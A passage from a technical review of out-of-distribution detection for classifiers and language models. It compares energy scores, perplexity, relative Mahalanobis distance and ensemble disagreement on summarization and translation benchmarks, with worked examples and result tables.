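These results do not show that the energy of an ordinary classifier can detect unfamiliar inputs equally well. *Breaking Down Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) proves that the best possible solution to this training problem is equivalent to a binary classifier that separates the familiar data from the extra pictures. The success of the training therefore depends on how well those pictures represent the unfamiliar inputs the model later receives. The penalties also set the level of the energy directly, which ordinary classifier training does not.

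### Whether energy tracks how common an input is

Liu and colleagues give a theoretical reason for the score's success. They conclude that energy scores are "provably aligned with the density of inputs", meaning that inputs which are rare in the training distribution get higher energy. *Boosting Out-of-distribution Detection with Typical Features* (2022) repeats this claim as a reason for using the score. Wu, Ye and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Energy-Based Model for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, set out the argument in full. They take the probability density of an input together with a label to be $e^{z_y(x)}/C$, where $C$ is whatever constant makes the total over all inputs and labels equal to 1. Summing over the labels and taking the negative logarithm gives

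$$-\log p(x) = E(x) + \log C$$

Because $C$ is the same for every input, ranking inputs by energy gives the same order as ranking them by density.

The algebra is correct, but the conclusion depends on the first assumption. Ordinary training fits a classifier to estimate the probability of each label given the input, $p(y \mid x)$, but not how common the input itself is.

Adding a number $c(x)$ to every logit for an input $x$ lowers its energy by $c(x)$ but does not change the label probabilities, the predictions or the training loss. Since $c(x)$ can differ between inputs, two classifiers can have the same loss and the same probabilities on every input and still rank the inputs in opposite orders by energy. If a classifier's logits are already log-probabilities, every input has an energy of 0, so the energy score cannot distinguish between inputs. Minimizing the loss does not determine which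 of these classifiers training produces.

Burapacheep and Li also conclude that energy computed from unconstrained logits does not necessarily reflect the log-likelihood of the input. Yixuan Li was one of the four researchers who introduced the original energy score, so she is partly revising her own earlier claim.

Good detection results do not show that energy estimates density. When Liu and colleagues tested how well different scores separate CIFAR-10 photographs from images of house numbers, energy had an AUROC of 0.91. A version of Glow that uses the labels, and does estimate the density of images, had only 0.64. If energy simply reproduced that model's density estimates, it would have done equally badly, so its better result suggests that classifier training supplies some other useful signal.

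Guglielmo and Masana offer further evidence that what the energy formula measures depends on how the network learns. They applied the formula to the values in a network's hidden layers and found that some layers separated familiar from unfamiliar pictures better than the logits did. Choosing the best layer with knowledge of the answers raised the AUROC to 0.903 on near shifts and 0.960 on far ones. But some of the high-performing layers gave unfamiliar pictures lower energy than familiar ones. This does not refute the density claim for the output layer, because hidden values are not logits, but it shows that an operator cannot tell from the formula alone whether high or low energy is suspect.

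### What training does to the logits

The constant-shift argument is about classifiers that could exist. A defender of the energy score can reply that gradient descent, the usual training procedure, is unlikely to produce an arbitrary shift, and Liu and colleagues argue something similar. Training raises the logit of the correct label and lowers the others. Because the correct label's term usually dominates the sum of exponentials, they expect training to lower the energy of familiar inputs overall.

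The gradient makes the reply more precise. For the usual loss, the negative log-probability of the correct label, the derivative with respect to each logit is

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial z_k} = p(k \mid x) - \mathbf{1}[k = y]$$

where the last term is 1 for the correct label and 0 for the rest. These derivatives add up to zero, so a step applied directly to the logits leaves their average where it was. Take the logits 5, 3 and 2, and suppose the first label is correct. The derivatives are about −0.16, 0.11 and 0.04. One full step moves the logits to 5.16, 2.89 and 1.96, and the energy falls from −5.17 to −5.29. In general, if the average logit stays fixed, concentrating probability on fewer labels tends to raise the log-partition value. Training that makes a model surer of its familiar examples should then lower their energy.

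This argument describes only a tendency, and it has several weaknesses. If the third label had been correct, the same step would have raised the energy from −5.17 to −4.62, because the model's confidence in the wrong label must first fall. More importantly, all inputs share the weights that training changes, so a step that lowers the energy of one familiar example can also lower the energy of unfamiliar inputs. The gradient on familiar data therefore doesn't guarantee an energy gap between familiar and unfamiliar inputs.

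The average logit also drifts in practice. A language model computes each token's logit as the dot product of $h$, an internal vector that represents the text so far, and $e_k$, the token's output embedding. The average logit is therefore $\mu \cdot h$, where $\mu$ is the average output embedding. *Output Embedding Centering for Stable LLM Pretraining* (Stollenwerk, Lokrantz and Hertzberg, 2026) cites earlier work that found a common shift in these embeddings away from zero. That work traced the shift to Adam, a standard training algorithm that rescales the gradient separately for each weight, so the changes to the logits need not cancel. In the paper's own experiments, the average logit of unprotected models diverged at high learning rates.

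A closer look at the average logit also shows exactly what energy adds to probability. Rearranging the softmax formula gives

$$\log \sum_{k=1}^{K} e^{z_k} = \bar{z} - \frac{1}{K} \sum_{k=1}^{K} \log p(k)$$

where $\bar{z}$ is the average logit. For 10, 8 and 7, the average logit is 8.33 and the second part contributes 1.84, which makes 10.17. For 5, 3 and 2, the average is 3.33 and the second part is again 1.84. The whole difference in energy comes from the average logit. If training really held that average constant, as the zero-sum argument suggests, energy would contain no information beyond the full list of probabilities. It could still differ from perplexity, which uses only one probability from each list. The defense of the score therefore has a cost, because the more firmly the gradient fixes the level of the logits, the less the energy score can add.

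### Guarantees and blind spots

A density guarantee is possible when developers restrict the classifier. Burapacheep and Li train a network whose internal vectors all have length 1, so each picture is a point on the surface of a sphere. They assume that the points for each class cluster around a central direction $\mu_k$, following a von Mises–Fisher distribution, which is roughly a bell curve on a sphere. They also assume equally common classes with equally tight clusters. The density of a point $v$ is then

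$$p(v) = \frac{A}{K} \sum_{k=1}^{K} e^{\mu_k \cdot v/\tau}$$

where $A$ is the same for every class and every point. The logarithm of the sum is the log-partition value of this classifier, so here it differs from the log-density only by a constant and, if $\tau$ is not 1, a change of scale.

On ImageNet, this method had an average false positive rate of 15.27% on far shifts and 48.15% on NINCO, compared with 38.39% and 60.58% for ordinary energy. The two methods differ in training as well as score, so the comparison doesn't isolate the value of the guarantee. The theorem also concerns the density of the internal vector under the assumed clusters. If the network maps an unfamiliar picture to the same point as a familiar one, the density at that point can't distinguish them.

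*FEVER-OOD* (Isaac-Medina, Che and colleagues, 2024) points out a related weakness in ordinary classifiers, which is that the final layer discards some differences between feature vectors. If a classifier has 500 features and 100 classes, there are at least 400 independent directions in which the features can change without changing any logit. An unfamiliar input that differs from a familiar one only in those directions has the same energy. Other directions change the logits only slightly, so a large difference in features can produce a small difference in energy. Modifying an existing energy-based method to reduce both problems cut its average false positive rate on 100 ImageNet classes from 39.98% to about 36%.

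Softmax confidence has the same limitation, since identical logits give identical probabilities. Different feature vectors are less likely to produce exactly the same logits in language models, which usually have many more tokens than features. Stollenwerk and colleagues, for instance, use a vocabulary of 50,304 tokens and illustrate their argument with vectors of 1,024 features. A final layer with these dimensions need not discard any direction in feature space completely, although some directions may still have little effect on the energy.

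### When training pushes the energy toward zero

Many developers of language models control the level of the logits because large logits can make training unstable. Computers store large numbers less precisely, and the softmax magnifies the resulting errors. Stollenwerk and colleagues give an example with one logit of 128.5 and ten of 128. The first token should have a probability of 0.142, but rounding 128.5 to 128 lowers it to 0.091.

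The most common remedy is the z-loss, which Google researchers introduced with the PaLM language model in 2022. It adds a penalty to the training loss at each step:

$$L_z = \lambda \left(\log \sum_{k \in V} e^{z_k}\right)^2, \qquad \lambda = 10^{-4}$$

The quantity in parentheses is the log-partition value, so the penalty is smallest when the energy is zero. The penalty is about 0.010 for the logits 10, 8 and 7, and about 0.003 for 5, 3 and 2. Both are small compared with the ordinary loss of 0.17 on the leading token, but that loss is the same for both sets of logits, so even a weak penalty shifts training toward the lower set. The z-loss removes some of the freedom that the constant-shift argument relies on, but it pushes the energy toward zero rather than toward a value that reflects the density of the input.

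Many open models use the technique. The Allen Institute for AI used it for OLMo 2 (*2 OLMo 2 Furious*, 2025), and Stollenwerk and colleagues also list OLMo 3 and Chameleon among the models that use it. *PLaMo-100B* (2024) describes a Japanese model trained with it, although the developers were not certain that it stabilized training. Other models use related methods. Baichuan 2 penalizes the square of the largest logit, and Gemma 2 passes every logit through a function that keeps it between −30 and 30.

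Stollenwerk and colleagues propose another remedy, which is to subtract the average output embedding $\mu$ from each token's embedding after every training step. This subtracts $\mu \cdot h$ from every logit, so the average logit becomes zero while all the probabilities stay the same. The model generates the same text with the same perplexity, but its energy scores change. Since $h$ varies with the text, the size of the change also varies, and two outputs can swap places in the energy ranking. The new scores can be calculated from the full list of probabilities alone.

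The effect of the z-loss on detection is harder to predict. If it held the log-partition value at zero for every input, the energy score would be useless. But the penalty is weak and acts only on training text, so values on unfamiliar text might still stand out. They could be unusually high or unusually low, and the energy score treats only high energy (a low log-partition value) as suspect. *PLaMo-100B* reports that when something went wrong in training, such as a bug, the z-loss often changed more than other measures did. This suggests that the log-partition value can respond to abnormal conditions even in a model trained with the penalty, but a training bug is very different from an unfamiliar input.

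Stollenwerk and colleagues compared training stability in models with 16 million to 221 million parameters. They did not test energy-based detectors, so their results don't show how much a z-loss reduces detection ability. An operator can at least compute the log-partition values on a sample of familiar text. If the values are all close to zero, there is less reason to expect the energy score to behave as it does for image classifiers.

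### Energy over a generated text

A language model has a separate set of logits at every step, so a score for a whole output has to combine many log-partition values. The usual choice is the average over the $T$ tokens of the output:

$$E(x, y) = -\frac{1}{T} \sum_{t=1}^{T} \log \sum_{v \in V} e^{z_{t,v}}$$

If a two-token output has the logits 10, 8 and 7 at its first step and 5, 3 and 2 at its second, the energies of the two steps are −10.17 and −5.17, and the energy score is their average, −7.67. As with perplexity, one unusual step in a long output has little effect on the average. The energy at each step, like token entropy, does not depend on which token the program picks at that step, although that choice affects every later step.

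The density argument is even weaker in this form. At the first step the log-partition value depends only on the input, but at later steps it also depends on the output so far. Even if each value measured how common its context was, the average would not be the log-density of the input, because it would also reflect a series of partly written outputs. Some of those contexts are also easy to continue whatever the input was about. After "the United States of", a model may give "America" a very high logit whether the article it is summarizing is familiar or not.

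Some tokens may also have high logits on almost every input. *TriScore* (2026) describes this problem for image classifiers, where some classes have consistently larger logits on familiar data even when the picture gives no stronger evidence for them. It subtracts each class's average logit over a sample of familiar data before computing the energy. The same correction is possible for tokens. It removes a fixed offset for each token, but it leaves any shift that varies from one input to another, including the kind the constant-shift argument describes.

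### Three quantities called energy

Papers on language models use "energy" for at least three quantities, and results for one do not automatically apply to the others. The table gives each quantity's value at a single step when the model produces its leading token.

| Quantity | Formula at one step | Logits 10, 8, 7 | Logits 5, 3, 2 | Access needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negative log-partition value (the energy score) | $-\log \sum_v e^{z_v}$ | −10.17 | −5.17 | All raw logits, or their log-partition value |
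| Target-logit energy | $-z_{y_t}$ | −10 | −5 | Raw logit of the token produced |
| Negative log-likelihood | $-\log p(y_t)$ | 0.17 | 0.17 | Log-probability of the token produced |

The negative log-likelihood equals the target-logit energy minus the energy score, which in the first example is −10 − (−10.17) = 0.17. Averaged over an output, the negative log-likelihood is the logarithm of perplexity, so it equals the average target-logit energy minus the average energy score. It therefore ranks outputs the same way as perplexity, whatever a paper calls it. Semantic Energy and spilled energy, two later methods for detecting hallucinations, build on these quantities in different ways.

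Rajwal, Das and Ghosal (2026), in *Do LLMs Know a Good Hypothesis When They See One?*, compare the target-logit energy with the negative log-likelihood, and call both of them energy scores. For each of 1,323 scientific papers, they gave a language model the background, the research question and one of 16 candidate hypotheses at a time. Only one of the 16 was the hypothesis the paper pursued. They averaged each score over the tokens of the hypothesis and counted how often the real hypothesis had the lowest value. Random guessing would pick it about 6% of the time.

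| Model | Negative log-likelihood | Target-logit energy |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 32.2% | 53.1% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 36.8% | 45.8% |
| Mistral 7B | 32.7% | 41.1% |
| GPT OSS 20B | 27.8% | 24.9% |
| Gemma 4 12B | 34.6% | 26.3% |
| Phi-4 | 32.7% | 24.6% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 35.2% | 13.5% |
| All seven | 33.1% | 32.8% |

The averages over the seven models are almost equal, but the results differ widely between models. The two scores differ only by the log-partition value, and the table shows that letting this value affect the ranking helped considerably in three models and hurt in the other four. The models also disagreed more with one another. All seven ranked the real hypothesis first for 167 papers under negative log-likelihood, but for only three papers under target-logit energy.

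Rajwal and colleagues conjecture that Gemma 2 did badly because its limit on logit size compresses the information that target-logit energy depends on. They warn that the 53.1% is the best of 14 combinations they tried. The real hypotheses may also have been better written than the alternatives, in which case both scores partly measure style. The results show that the level of the logits can be informative in one language model and misleading in another, although the task is neither OOD detection nor hallucination detection.

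An operator's access to the model limits which of these quantities they can compute. Perplexity needs only the log-probability of each token produced. Neither the energy score nor target-logit energy can be computed from log-probabilities, even from the complete list, because the softmax removes any constant added to all the logits. For example, the logits 10, 8 and 7 give the same log-probabilities as 5, 3 and 2.

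Rajwal and colleagues ran into this limit with GPT-5, which they used through Microsoft's Azure service. They report that the interface does not expose token-level logits, so they could not compute their scores and instead prompted the model to list its five most plausible candidates. All three quantities are available for open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. A commercial provider could support the energy score without releasing all the logits by returning one more number per token, the log-partition value. The target-logit energy could then also be computed from that number and the token's log-probability.

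## Detecting unfamiliar inputs in summarization and translation

Ren and colleagues compared perplexity and the energy score on generated summaries. They gave their BBC summarizer, the large version of PEGASUS, documents from five other collections. The near shifts were CNN/Daily Mail and Newsroom, which contains articles from 38 major publications. The far shifts were personal stories from Reddit and two collections of conversations, ForumSum and SAMSum.

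They also trained a translation model on English–French sentence pairs from WMT15, a 2015 machine translation workshop. They tested the model on nine collections, including news, legal and medical texts, film subtitles and Reddit comments.

Both tests compare each of these collections with unused examples from the training collection. The table gives the AUROCs for summarization.

| Score | CNN and Daily Mail | Newsroom | Reddit | ForumSum | SAMSum |
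|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.424 | 0.665 | 0.909 | 0.800 | 0.851 |
| Energy score | 0.460 | 0.592 | 0.960 | 0.899 | 0.981 |
| Mean token probability | 0.343 | 0.616 | 0.877 | 0.715 | 0.826 |
| Perplexity, average of 10 dropout samples | 0.497 | 0.774 | 0.976 | 0.947 | 0.956 |
| Mahalanobis distance, input | 0.651 | 0.799 | 0.974 | 0.977 | 0.995 |
| RMD, input | 0.828 | 0.930 | 0.998 | 0.997 | 0.999 |
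| Mahalanobis distance, output | 0.944 | 0.933 | 0.985 | 0.973 | 0.985 |
| RMD, output | 0.958 | 0.962 | 0.998 | 0.993 | 0.998 |
| Logistic regression, input | 0.997 | 0.959 | 1.000 | 0.999 | 0.998 |
| Logistic regression, output | 0.989 | 0.982 | 1.000 | 0.998 | 0.997 |

The energy score did better than perplexity on all three far shifts and worse on Newsroom. Both scores fell below chance on the CNN and Daily Mail articles.

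The dropout row shows perplexity averaged over ten summaries from the same model. Dropout switches off random parts of a network during training, and leaving it on afterwards makes the model generate a somewhat different summary each time. Averaging improved detection on every collection, but generation took ten times as much computation, and detection remained at chance level for the CNN and Daily Mail articles.

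### Why perplexity and energy miss a change of publisher

Perplexity measures how predictable an output is, and some kinds of text are hard to predict even when they are familiar. Vazhentsev, Tsvigun and colleagues (2023) give an example in *Efficient Out-of-Domain Detection for Sequence to Sequence Models*. They fine-tuned one BART summarizer on BBC articles and another on film critics' reviews, then tested each on the other's material. They ranked inputs by the perplexity of the model's most confident candidate summary.

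The reviews tended to have higher perplexity than the BBC articles under both models. Perplexity therefore separated the unfamiliar reviews from BBC articles with an AUROC of 0.74 for the BBC model. For the review model, the AUROC was only 0.23, because the familiar reviews had higher perplexity than the unfamiliar BBC articles in 77% of pairs.

The BBC summaries may be hard to predict in the same way. Maynez and colleagues found that most of them contain details missing from the article, which a model trained to imitate them has to guess. A CNN or Daily Mail article that states its main point plainly could be easier to summarize, even if the model was never trained on articles from that publisher. The model may also copy a sentence from the article, as it did with the football report, which makes the next word easy to predict. These explanations are conjectures about PEGASUS, but researchers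 have observed translation models copying unfamiliar inputs with high confidence.

The energy score might have avoided the problem because it also depends on the level of the logits. However, a summary of an American news article is still a short English news sentence, so averaging over its tokens may hide any difference due to the new publisher.

The decoder's final hidden states, the vectors from which the model computes its logits, do differ between familiar and unfamiliar inputs. Output RMD uses them to reach 0.958 on the CNN and Daily Mail articles. The energy score reduces each vector to a single number, and perplexity uses only the probability of one token, so both discard information about the direction in which a vector differs from the usual ones. RMD keeps that information by comparing the vectors with those from familiar text.

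### Relative Mahalanobis distance

To compute RMD for an input, the program first averages the encoder's final hidden states over all $L$ input tokens:

$$z = \frac{1}{L} \sum_{i=1}^{L} h_i$$

This gives one vector per document. The researchers computed such vectors for 10,000 BBC training articles and fitted a Gaussian to them, which means recording their mean $\mu$ and their covariance matrix $\Sigma$. The covariance matrix describes how much the vectors vary in each direction. The Mahalanobis distance of a new document, here in its squared form, is

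$$\mathrm{MD}(z) = (z - \mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (z - \mu)$$

A deviation counts for less in a direction in which the training articles themselves vary a lot. The researchers then fitted another Gaussian to 10,000 documents from C4, a large collection of web pages that represents text in general. RMD is the difference between the two distances:

$$\mathrm{RMD}(z) = \mathrm{MD}(z) - \mathrm{MD}_0(z)$$

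where $\mathrm{MD}_0$ is the distance from the background Gaussian. A positive value suggests that the document is unfamiliar.

A two-coordinate example shows why the subtraction helps. Suppose coordinates $a$ and $b$ both have variance 1 in the training and background data, and the means differ only in $a$, which averages 0 in the training data and 3 in the background. A familiar but unusual document at $a = 0$, $b = 3$ has a Mahalanobis distance of 9, while an unfamiliar one at $a = 2.5$, $b = 0$ has a distance of 6.25, so the plain distance wrongly ranks the familiar document as more suspect. Their background distances are 18 and 0.25, which give RMDs of −9 and 6 and correctly rank the unfamiliar document as more suspect. The deviation in $b$ cancels because it does not help distinguish the two sources.

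Apart from a constant, the Mahalanobis distance is −2 times the log-density of the Gaussian, so subtracting the background distance is equivalent to dividing by a second likelihood. This makes RMD a likelihood ratio computed on hidden states instead of words. On the summarization inputs, the subtraction raised the AUROC from 0.651 to 0.828 for CNN and Daily Mail articles and from 0.799 to 0.930 for Newsroom.

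Output RMD uses the decoder's hidden states, averaged over the summary. Ren and colleagues fitted the training Gaussian to states from summaries by BBC journalists, and the background Gaussian to states from summaries the model generated for C4 documents. This meant they didn't need human summaries of web pages, and it fitted the background Gaussian to outputs like those the model tends to produce for unfamiliar documents. Output RMD may therefore respond partly to badly written summaries. Ren and colleagues suggest that this is why output distances did better than input distances in summarization, since repetitive or irrelevant summaries look very different from human ones.

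Logistic regression uses the same two sets of vectors but learns a boundary between them. It computes a weighted sum of the coordinates, with weights chosen to separate training examples from background examples. A higher sum means the document is more likely to be out-of-distribution. When the two Gaussians have the same covariance matrix, RMD is also a weighted sum plus a constant, which is $6a - 9$ in the example above. RMD is more flexible because it estimates a separate covariance matrix for each set.

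On the near shifts, logistic regression usually had the higher AUROC, reaching 0.997 for CNN and Daily Mail articles when it used the input. These articles share almost as many words with the training data as BBC articles left out of training do, so the classifier may have learned to recognize the publisher's style or formatting. Its scores for near and far shifts overlapped heavily. RMD's scores for news articles from other publishers fell between its scores for BBC articles and conversations. This ordering is more useful to an operator who wants to accept mild shifts and reject severe ones.

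Both methods need access to hidden states, a sample of the training data and a sample of background data. Perplexity and the energy score need none of these, although choosing a threshold for them still requires some familiar examples. Someone using a model through a commercial API may be able to compute perplexity but not RMD.

### Translation and the legal texts

Ren and colleagues report energy scores only for the summarizer. For the translation model, they fitted the Gaussians to 100,000 training pairs and 100,000 pairs from ParaCrawl, a collection of translated web pages. The table lists word overlap and BLEURT alongside the AUROCs. Word overlap is the share of distinct words in a test sample that also occur in a sample of the training data. BLEURT is an automatic measure of translation quality, and higher scores are better.

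| Test sentences | Perplexity | Input RMD | Output RMD | Word overlap | BLEURT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unused WMT15 training pairs (familiar) | – | – | – | 45.4% | 0.674 |
| News, 2014 | 0.570 | 0.798 | 0.786 | 39.0% | 0.731 |
| News discussions, 2015 (development set) | 0.496 | 0.866 | 0.858 | 40.7% | 0.664 |
| News discussions, 2015 (test set) | 0.494 | 0.863 | 0.861 | 39.0% | 0.671 |
| Law | 0.392 | 0.389 | 0.355 | 48.8% | 0.781 |
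| Medicine | 0.363 | 0.840 | 0.845 | 33.5% | 0.643 |
| Koran | 0.657 | 0.957 | 0.939 | 32.6% | 0.491 |
| Information technology | 0.343 | 0.959 | 0.951 | 35.9% | 0.588 |
| Subtitles | 0.359 | 0.969 | 0.959 | 38.6% | 0.552 |
| Reddit comments | 0.633 | 0.943 | 0.922 | 31.4% | 0.565 |

Perplexity was a poor detector throughout, with AUROCs from 0.343 to 0.657. It was most misleading on the information technology texts and the subtitles, where translations tended to have lower perplexity than translations of familiar sentences despite being worse. RMD detected both collections with AUROCs above 0.95.

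The legal texts are the exception. The test treats them as unfamiliar because they come from a separate collection, but output RMD had an AUROC of 0.355, which means that a legal sentence looked more typical of the training data than a held-out training sentence did in almost two thirds of pairs. With sentences from C4 as the background data, the AUROC fell to 0.259. Logistic regression on the outputs did no better than chance, at 0.507.

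The other columns suggest that the label is wrong. The legal texts share more of their words with the training data than the unused training pairs do. When Ren and colleagues also counted sequences of two, three and four words, the overall overlap was 7.7% for the legal texts and 8.3% for the unused pairs, while no other collection exceeded 5.1%. The legal translations also had the highest BLEU score, which measures how many word sequences a translation shares with a human reference. They scored 53.8, compared with 41.8 for familiar sentences.

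A likely reason is that WMT training data contain a lot of official language. *Wat zei je?* (Xiao, Gomez and Gal, 2020) used German–English data from the same workshop series, and 1.9 million of the 4.6 million sentence pairs came from European Parliament proceedings. If the English–French data have a similar composition, legal prose is close to the center of the training distribution. Consistent with this, the plain Mahalanobis distance of the legal inputs had an AUROC of 0.511, so they were about as far from the training data as unused training sentences were. With RMD, the AUROC fell below 0.5, which suggests that the legal texts are farther than usual from ordinary web text.

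The 2014 news sentences raise the opposite problem. Input RMD separated them from familiar sentences with an AUROC of 0.798, which counts as successful detection. But their translations scored higher than those of familiar sentences on BLEURT and slightly lower on BLEU (39.8 against 41.8), so a system that rejected these sentences would discard translations of about normal quality.

Labeling texts by source affects how good a detector appears. Output RMD has an average AUROC of 0.831 over the nine collections and 0.890 without the legal texts. Source labels are still useful because they are easy to assign and do not depend on the detector. Relabeling texts by their distance in the model's hidden states would make RMD correct by definition, and labels based on word overlap would favor detectors that respond to vocabulary. It is better to report overlap and output quality next to each AUROC,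 as Ren and colleagues did, so that readers can judge whether a missed detection matters.

### Disagreement between models

A model's confidence on an unfamiliar input may depend on random factors in its training. Models that fit the training data equally well can give different outputs for such an input, and ensemble methods use this disagreement to score how unfamiliar the input is.

Xiao and colleagues create the variation with dropout, so they need to train only one model. They generate $N$ translations of a sentence, each with different parts of the network switched off, and compare every pair:

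$$\mathrm{BLEUVar}(x) = \frac{1}{N(N-1)} \sum_{i \neq j} \left(1 - \mathrm{BLEU}(y_i, y_j)\right)^2$$

BLEU runs from 0 to 1 here, so identical translations give a score of 0. If every pair has a BLEU of 0.2, the score is 0.64.

The paper tests a German–English model on Dutch sentences, which the model could not translate even though Dutch shares much of its vocabulary with German. Its attempts at one sentence about debtor countries contained strings such as "rivalrivalrival" and differed greatly from each other, so BLEUVar, which measures that disagreement, was 0.86. Average BLEUVar for Dutch ranged from 0.48 for the shortest translations to 0.70 for the longest, while no length group of German sentences averaged more than 0.28. In the paper's histograms, BLEUVar separates the two languages much more clearly than the two probability scores do, but the paper gives no AUROC for this test.

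Malinin and Gales (2020), in *Uncertainty Estimation in Autoregressive Structured Prediction*, trained ten English–German models from different random starting points. At each step, the ensemble's probability for a token is the average of the ten models' probabilities. They distinguish total uncertainty from knowledge uncertainty, which is the part that comes from disagreement between the models. One of their measures of disagreement, reverse mutual information (RMI), has a simple form for a single translation:

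$$\mathrm{RMI}(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{M} \sum_{m=1}^{M} \log \mathrm{PPL}_m(y \mid x) - \log \mathrm{PPL}_{\text{ens}}(y \mid x)$$

where $M$ is the number of models. Suppose a translation consists of one token. If two models both give it a probability of 0.5, the ensemble's perplexity is 2 and the RMI is 0. If one model gives it 0.9 and the other 0.1, the ensemble's perplexity is still 2, but the RMI is 0.51. RMI can therefore separate an input with several good translations from one that the models handle inconsistently.

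The table gives AUROCs for telling four kinds of unfamiliar input from ordinary English news. The last column combines the five most probable translations.

| Unfamiliar input | Perplexity of the ensemble | RMI, top translation | RMI, five translations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcripts of audiobooks | 0.718 | 0.733 | 0.750 |
| English sentences in random word order | 0.827 | 0.962 | 0.965 |
| French sentences | 0.185 | 0.709 | 0.796 |
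| German sentences | 0.287 | 0.760 | 0.892 |

When the input was in French or German, the models often copied it into the output with high confidence. This gave the foreign sentences a lower perplexity than the English ones, so perplexity was not a useful detector even when averaged over ten models. Measures of disagreement between the models were much less sensitive to copying. An unfamiliar input also does not always lead to a bad output, since a copied German sentence is reasonable for a system that is supposed to produce German.

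Malinin and Gales object to Xiao and colleagues' use of BLEU to compare translations, because every model has to generate its own translation, which takes a lot of computation, and because longer translations can differ in wording in more places. On the audiobook transcripts, Malinin and Gales's version of the BLEU comparison had an AUROC of 0.651, compared with 0.750 for RMI. Xiao and colleagues' figures only partly support the objection about length. BLEUVar rose steadily with length for Dutch, but for German it was higher for translations of up to ten words than for those of 31 to 50.

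Ren and colleagues cite both papers as the source of their dropout baseline, but they averaged the perplexity of the samples and did not measure how much the samples disagreed. Their result of 0.497 on CNN and Daily Mail articles is therefore weak evidence against BLEUVar or RMI.

### Distances compared with ensembles

Vazhentsev and colleagues compared measures of disagreement with distances. For translation, they fine-tuned five copies of mBART, a multilingual encoder-decoder model with 611 million parameters, for each of two language pairs, English–German and English–Russian. They used the Mahalanobis distance of the averaged encoder states, without a background Gaussian, and did not test the energy score. For the RMI column, they computed RMI at each token and then averaged the values.

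| Translation model | Unfamiliar input | Perplexity | BLEUVar | RMI | Encoder distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English–German | Random word order | 0.55 | 0.54 | 0.77 | 1.00 |
| English–German | French sentences | 0.33 | 0.49 | 0.58 | 0.92 |
| English–German | Audiobook transcripts | 0.78 | 0.85 | 0.97 | 1.00 |
| English–German | Reddit comments | 0.58 | 0.56 | 0.66 | 0.75 |
| English–Russian | Random word order | 0.88 | 0.78 | 0.82 | 0.95 |
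| English–Russian | French sentences | 0.88 | 0.76 | 0.65 | 0.74 |
| English–Russian | Audiobook transcripts | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.86 |
| English–Russian | Reddit comments | 0.74 | 0.55 | 0.70 | 0.72 |

For English–German, the encoder distance was the best of the four in every test. The model again copied French sentences. For example, it reproduced "Son côté humain est ressorti" ("his human side came out") unchanged. On a scale from 0 to 1, the perplexity-based score for this sentence was 0.05, while the encoder distance was 0.97. The distance is high because it depends on what the encoder computes from the French sentence, regardless of how confidently the decoder copies it.

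The ranking changed for English–Russian, where perplexity beat the encoder distance on three of the four kinds of input, including by 0.14 on French sentences and 0.12 on audiobook transcripts. This may be because Russian uses a different alphabet, so a model trained to output Cyrillic is less likely to copy French with confidence. The training sets also differed in size, with 62 million sentence pairs for Russian and 5.9 million for German, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the language.

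Some of the high figures may also reflect superficial differences. The audiobook transcripts that the researchers print as examples are all in capital letters, which an encoder can detect without being sensitive to the style of spoken English. Reddit comments are closer to what a translation service might receive, and no score in the table exceeded 0.75 on them.

Distances have a more consistent advantage in summarization. Vazhentsev and colleagues tested every pairing of BBC articles, emails, film reviews and debate arguments, and the encoder distance had an AUROC of at least 0.87 in all of them. When a model trained on reviews received BBC articles, the encoder distance scored 1.00, while RMI, which measures disagreement between models, scored 0.10. Disagreement scores can therefore reverse, as perplexity does.

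Computing distances also takes much less time than running an ensemble. In one translation test, generating the outputs with a single model took 834 seconds, and computing the encoder distance added 152. BLEUVar took 4,110 seconds in total, and the ensemble of five models took 9,533, not counting the time to train the extra models.

### Models without a clear training distribution

These four studies used encoder-decoder models, most of them trained on a named dataset for a single task. Decoder-only models can be fine-tuned under the same conditions, as Zhang and colleagues did with Llama 2. An operator could compute RMD from a decoder-only model by averaging the hidden states of the prompt.

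That average may behave differently, because each hidden state in a decoder-only model depends only on the tokens before it. Even in an encoder, small changes in how the states are combined can greatly affect detection. With Vazhentsev and colleagues' English–Russian model, averaging the states of the last encoder layer gave an AUROC of 0.86 on the audiobook transcripts. Averaging over all layers and then taking the maximum of each coordinate over the tokens gave 0.13. Anyone who applies RMD to a different architecture would have to test again how best to combine the states.

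RMD has a more basic problem with general-purpose models. It contrasts the training data with general text, but the two are nearly the same for a model trained on much of the public web. If the two Gaussians were identical, every input would have an RMD of exactly zero. The operator therefore has to choose a narrower reference collection, such as past requests to the service, and the score then measures how far an input departs from expected use.

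Vazhentsev and colleagues tested question answering with T5, an encoder-decoder model, without fine-tuning it on RuBQ, the collection of questions they treated as familiar. The encoder distance still separated English RuBQ questions from their Russian versions with an AUROC of 1.00, from questions in random word order with 0.95, and from Mintaka, a different collection of English questions, with 0.87. The perplexity-based score had AUROCs of 0.53 to 0.54 on all three.

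Distance from a chosen reference can thus detect unfamiliar inputs even when the model never trained on that reference, but inputs that resemble it can still be hard for the model. A larger version of T5 answered only 17.0% of the English RuBQ questions correctly, compared with 11.6% of the Mintaka questions, so even a perfect detector of unfamiliar questions would have let through mostly wrong answers.

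## Deciding when to withhold an output

A system can predict how good each output is and withhold those likely to be poor, instead of testing whether the input is unfamiliar. Ren and colleagues call this selective generation. Withholding may mean hiding a summary or turning off a translation feature. The abstention rate is the share of outputs the system withholds.

A quality-against-abstention curve shows how well a score works at every abstention rate. The evaluator removes outputs in order from most to least suspect and plots the average quality of the rest. Suppose four outputs have scores of 1, 3, 4 and 5, where higher is more suspect, and quality marks of 5, 2, 4 and 1. Withholding the output that scored 5 raises the average quality from 3 to 3.67, but withholding the next one lowers it to 3.5, because that output was good. At an abstention rate of 75%, only the best output remains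 and the average is 5. A better scoring method raises the curve at lower abstention rates.

Researchers also use such curves for large language models that solve problems in several steps. *Knowing When to Quit* (2026) reports that on GSM8K, a collection of school mathematics problems, the answers given have an accuracy of 0.92 when the system abstains on 10% of problems and 0.99 when it abstains on 90%. The method can abandon an answer partway through, which saves computation.

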